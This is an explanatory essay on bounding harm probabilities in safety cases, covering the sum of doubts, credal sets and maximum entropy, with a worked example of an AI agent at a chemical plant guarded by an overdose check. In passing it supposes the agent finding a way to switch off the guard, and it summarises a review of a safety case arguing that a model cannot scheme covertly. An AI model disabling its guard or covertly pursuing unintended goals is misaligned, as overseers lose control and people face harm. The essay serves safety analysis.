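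Redundant premises reduce a conclusion's uncertainty less than intuition suggests. In one example, 1,000 people each report being a Democrat, and each report has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion that more than 900 of them are Democrats can still have an uncertainty of 0.2, because the errors may all occur together. If the errors were independent, the uncertainty would be practically zero. Adams and Levine call arguments that rely on independence in this way "deceptively deductive", because they treat independence as an empirical assumption and not as part of the deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* names them as defenders of the dominant position, that probability logic belongs entirely to deductive logic.

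Their results for premises that can't all be true show that a bound can be low because the assessments are close to contradiction, which is a reason for caution in safety work. Suppose that at most two of three reports can be true, and that each has an uncertainty of at most 0.4. The expected number of true reports is then at least 1.8, so the probability that fewer than two are true is at most 0.2. This bound is half the limit on each report's uncertainty. If that limit is lowered to 1/3, the bound falls to 0, and any lower limit would make the assessments contradictory. A bound that is low for this reason may also be unstable in the sense that Troffaes and Hable describe.

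Adams and Levine suggest taking most care over the premises with the largest weights. They caution, however, that evidence about one premise also changes the probabilities of the others unless they are independent of it, and worst cases involve extreme dependence. At the plant, an inspection that finds a faulty chlorine sensor should change the engineers' limits on both F and G.

### The sum of doubts in safety cases

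If every premise is essential, the largest possible uncertainty of the conclusion is the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum is larger. Safety engineers call this formula the "sum of doubts". It is part of Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express the confidence such a case deserves. The sum of doubts is the most cautious of the rules they use to put numbers on that confidence.

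*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* mistakenly lists independence of the claims among the assumptions behind this rule. The rule is a Fréchet bound, so it holds under any dependence between the claims. It is also demanding. In the paper's fragment of a case about cyberattacks, which has seven components, 95 percent confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component.

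The rule's results shrink at every level of an argument and hardly depend on the argument's structure, so Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a formula according to how the subclaims relate to one another. Three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 can give very different results:

| Relation between the subclaims | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All are necessary, dependence unknown (sum of doubts) | 0.55 |
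| All are necessary and independent | 0.612 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | 0.85 |
| Each addresses all the concerns, dependence unknown | 0.9 |
| Each addresses all the concerns, with independent doubts | 0.997 |

The difference between 0.55 and 0.9 comes from the structure of the argument, which a reviewer can check by reading the case. Going from 0.9 to 0.997, which reduces the doubt from 0.1 to 0.003, requires independence, and independence needs separate evidence.

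Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of that evidence can make two sources yield less confidence than one. In one example, testing gives 95 percent confidence that software contains no unreachable code, and a separate static analysis gives 90 percent. If the doubts were independent, the combined confidence would be 99.5 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by their 90 percent confidence that the two methods are diverse and independent, which gives 89.5 percent. Doubt about independence is a reason to fall back to the 95 percent from testing alone, but not to go below it.

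They still recommend the sum of doubts as a supplement that shows where to investigate further. It suits this purpose well because each subclaim has a multiplier of 1, so a single weak one immediately lowers the total.

### Evidence left out of the program

The engineers don't have to use everything they know. Leaving out a true assessment, like leaving out a non-linear statement, enlarges the credal set or leaves it unchanged, so the bound rises or stays the same. Adding a false assessment is dangerous because it can remove the true distribution from the set.

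A new assessment lowers the bound if and only if every worst-case distribution violates it. If even one satisfies it, that distribution stays in the credal set and still gives the harm a probability of 0.006. At the plant, all the worst cases have x1 = 0.006 and x2 = 0.014, while x3, the probability of a guard failure without an overdose order, ranges from 0 to 0.044.

| Candidate assessment | What the worst cases have | New bound |
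|---|---|---|
| P(G) ≤ 0.01 | P(G) from 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.006 |
| P(G) ≤ 0.004 | P(G) from 0.006 to 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Blocked overdose orders in at most 1 percent of runs | 1.4 percent | 0.0043 |
| F and G independent | P(G given F) = 0.3, P(G) at most 0.05 | 0.001 |

A single worst case can make a limit look useful when it wouldn't lower the bound. For example, a solver might return the worst case with P(G) = 0.05, which violates P(G) ≤ 0.01. The engineers can check the limit by adding the constraint P(H) ≥ 0.006 to the program and minimising P(G). The minimum is 0.006, so only a limit on P(G) below that lowers the bound.

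The limit on blocked orders is attractive because the guard can log every order it blocks. The conditional assessment implies that x1 is at most 3/7 of x2, so a limit of 0.01 on x2 limits x1 to about 0.0043.

Independence lowers the bound the most, to 0.001, but the engineers don't need to assume either independence or epistemic irrelevance. Showing directly that P(G given F) ≤ 0.05 gives the same bound.

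The football example of Walley and colleagues shows how to rank missing evidence before collecting any. Team X's upper probability of winning the tournament is 0.53 when nobody has assessed how five tied patterns of results would be resolved. An upper limit on X's chance of winning in one of these patterns lowers the bound by the pattern's probability times the difference between 1 and the limit. The five probabilities are 0.07, 0.04, 0.04, 0.035 and 0.02, so the assessor should begin with the first pattern, in which X and Y draw and both beat Z. The assessor's upper limit of 0.75 for that pattern lowers the bound by 0.0175, about half of the total reduction from all five.

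### Deciding what to measure next

These tests lead to a procedure:

1. List the possible measurements, with their costs and the results the engineers can realistically expect.
2. Choose a target for the harm bound. For each measurement, find the lowest value of the measured quantity among distributions that give the harm at least the target probability. A limit at or below this threshold proves the target.
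3. Set aside measurements that are unlikely to reach their thresholds. Add the expected results of the others to the program, singly and in combination, and solve it again.
4. Carry out the measurement or combination that offers the most for its cost, enter the actual result, and start again.

Suppose the target at the plant is 0.002. The table assumes that every test is clean and uses separate 95 percent limits, as the original assessments do:

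| Measurement | Limit required | Clean tests required | Tests already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without an overdose order | P(F) ≤ 0.0067 | 448 | 149 |
| Ordinary checks of the guard | P(G) ≤ 0.002 | 1,497 | 59 |
| Injected overdose orders that the guard blocks | P(G given F) ≤ 0.1 | 29 | 9 |

Twenty more injected orders would be enough, compared with 299 more runs or 1,438 more ordinary checks. The conditional limit is still so loose that a few tests can lower it a long way. Ranking the limits by how fast each moves the bound would have put P(F), at 0.3, ahead of the conditional limit, at 0.02, because these rates don't include how far each limit can be lowered. The injected orders must still resemble real ones, or the new limit will be false.

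Two measurements can lower the bound together even if neither lowers it alone. Suppose the engineers have shown that channels 2 and 3 fail together with probability at most 0.001, which lowers the bound for the three channels to 0.011. Adding the same limit for only channels 1 and 2, or only channels 1 and 3, does not lower it further, because channel 1's failures can still coincide with those of the channel it has no joint limit with. Adding both limits lowers the bound to 0.003.

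Every limit based on a test adds a chance of error, so a measurement that barely lowers the bound may not be worth including. Optimal Uncertainty Quantification describes a similar way to choose experiments, by comparing their possible results.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first. The score is the probability that a doubt is justified plus the gain in confidence from refuting it, all divided by the effort required. With illustrative numbers, the doubt that monitoring might miss a new kind of cyberattack scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt that managers might delay a shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85.

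Adding the first two terms is questionable because a doubt that is probably justified can rank first even if it has no effect on the conclusion, as a doubt about the plant's limit on P(G) could. Multiplying the terms would avoid this problem, and it gives the same order in the example.

### Filling the gaps with maximum entropy

Some analysts prefer a single estimate to a bound. The *maximum entropy* method, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, selects the distribution in the credal set with the highest entropy, −Σj xj·log xj, which is the most even distribution the assessments allow. At the plant, the method sets P(F) to 0.02 and P(G) to 0.05, the permitted values closest to one half. No assessment links F and G, so the method treats them as independent and gives the harm a probability of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

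This is an estimate, not a bound, since the credal set contains distributions that make the harm six times as probable. It also responds differently to new evidence than the upper probability does. If the engineers learn that the guard fails on at least 20 percent of overdose orders, the maximum entropy estimate rises from 0.001 to 0.004, while the upper probability stays at 0.006. The earlier estimate was too low because it was computed without this true evidence.

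The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers describe the outcomes. With no assessments, the estimated probability of harm is 1/4 in the four-atom model. Splitting the atom "neither" according to whether the chlorine sensor is faulty reduces the estimate to 1/5, even though the split adds no information about harm. The upper probability is 1 in both models.

A single number is still useful for decisions that weigh costs against expected harm, and so is its distance from the bound. Adams and Levine make a similar comparison for a conclusion that requires at least two of three premises, each with an uncertainty of 0.1. The conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as 0.15 in general but is only 0.028 if the premises are independent. They take the difference to measure how much the conclusion relies on unstated independence assumptions. At the plant, the gap between 0.001 and 0.006 likewise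 comes from the unknown connection between the agent's errors and the guard's failures, which the injected orders would test.

### Harm routes missing from the model

A missing outcome is a more serious problem than missing evidence. Suppose a supplier can deliver the wrong chemical, which would harm people without any overdose order or guard failure. Let R be the event that harm occurs by this or any other route outside the model, and let r be an upper limit on its probability. Then

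P(H or R) ≤ P(H) + P(R) ≤ 0.006 + r.

No lower bound follows, because the two kinds of harm may never coincide. With no limit on r, the upper bound is 1, which is vacuous.

Leaving R out of the model has the same effect as adding the assessment P(R) ≤ 0. This shrinks the credal set and can exclude the true distribution, whereas leaving out an assessment enlarges the set. The assessment P(R) ≤ 0 would have a multiplier of 1, compared with 0.3 for the limit on P(F), so the bound is most sensitive to this unstated limit. Checking the certificate can't reveal the problem, because the certificate covers only the atoms in the program.

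Engineers can state the assumption explicitly by adding an atom for "harm by any other route" and asking someone to defend a value of r. The plant's own record is little help here, because if 3,000 runs without any harm support a limit of 0.001 on R, they support the same limit on all harm at the plant, which is already tighter than the model's 0.006. Records from plants without an AI agent are more useful, because deliveries and pipes can fail there too, but they can't cover routes that the agent itself creates, such as finding a way to switch off the guard.

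An outside review of an AI safety case illustrates the problem. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Such harm, it said, requires both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and tests suggested that the model lacked at least one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers drew up their own list of routes to severe harm and concluded that ordinary unreliability could be enough.

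Their main counterexamples are human errors that passed through normal controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, a software error made the trading firm Knight Capital send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike crash shows that severe harm doesn't require stealth.

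The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind meant the case to cover mistakes as well as misalignment. If it covers only misalignment, the main argument could still hold for that narrower claim, but it would be wrong to treat the result as a bound on all severe harm. The reviewers' examples show that there are other routes to severe harm, but they don't give a value for r.

Researchers have not agreed on how to draw up a complete list of hazardous events. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that it is unclear which ones developers of frontier AI should identify. For example, a badly specified goal is a well-known hazard, but some analyses seem to include it only if the system is also superintelligent and scheming.

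Safety cases can at least treat completeness as a claim with its own doubt. In an example Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, a system is safe if its developers have eliminated two hazards and the hazard list is complete. Under an older method, reducing confidence in the list from 99.9 to 0.01 percent lowered confidence in safety only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby instead multiply the 90 percent confidence that both hazards are gone by the confidence in the list, so 85 percent confidence in the list gives 76.5 percent overall. Adding the two doubts, 10 and 15 percent, and subtracting the sum from 100 gives 75 percent and doesn't require independence.

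They also give a formula for the total risk when the argument itself may be wrong:

R = P_ok·R_ok + (1 − P_ok)·R_not-ok

Here R is the overall risk, P_ok is the confidence in the argument, and the other two terms are the risks if the argument is right and if it is wrong. The earlier bound of about 0.155 combined the plant's three doubts of 5 percent and assumed that harm was certain if any limit was false. If the engineers can defend a risk of at most 0.1 in that case, the bound falls to 0.85 × 0.006 + 0.15 × 0.1, or about 0.020.

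For unfamiliar AI harms, there may be no evidence for such a limit. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes this problem for new kinds of cyberattack. Developers can't test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the safety case relies on monitoring after release. But monitoring may miss these attacks too, and developers can't assess that risk without knowing what the attacks are. The paper suggests putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand unforeseen harms.

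Progress on the numbers is slow. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines RobotCorp, a safety case that reuses Google DeepMind's argument as supporting evidence. The safety case replaces the undefined "severe harm" with a numerical threshold, but in August 2026 it was still too immature to include figures for confidence or remaining doubt, and nobody had gathered the evidence for its new safety controls.
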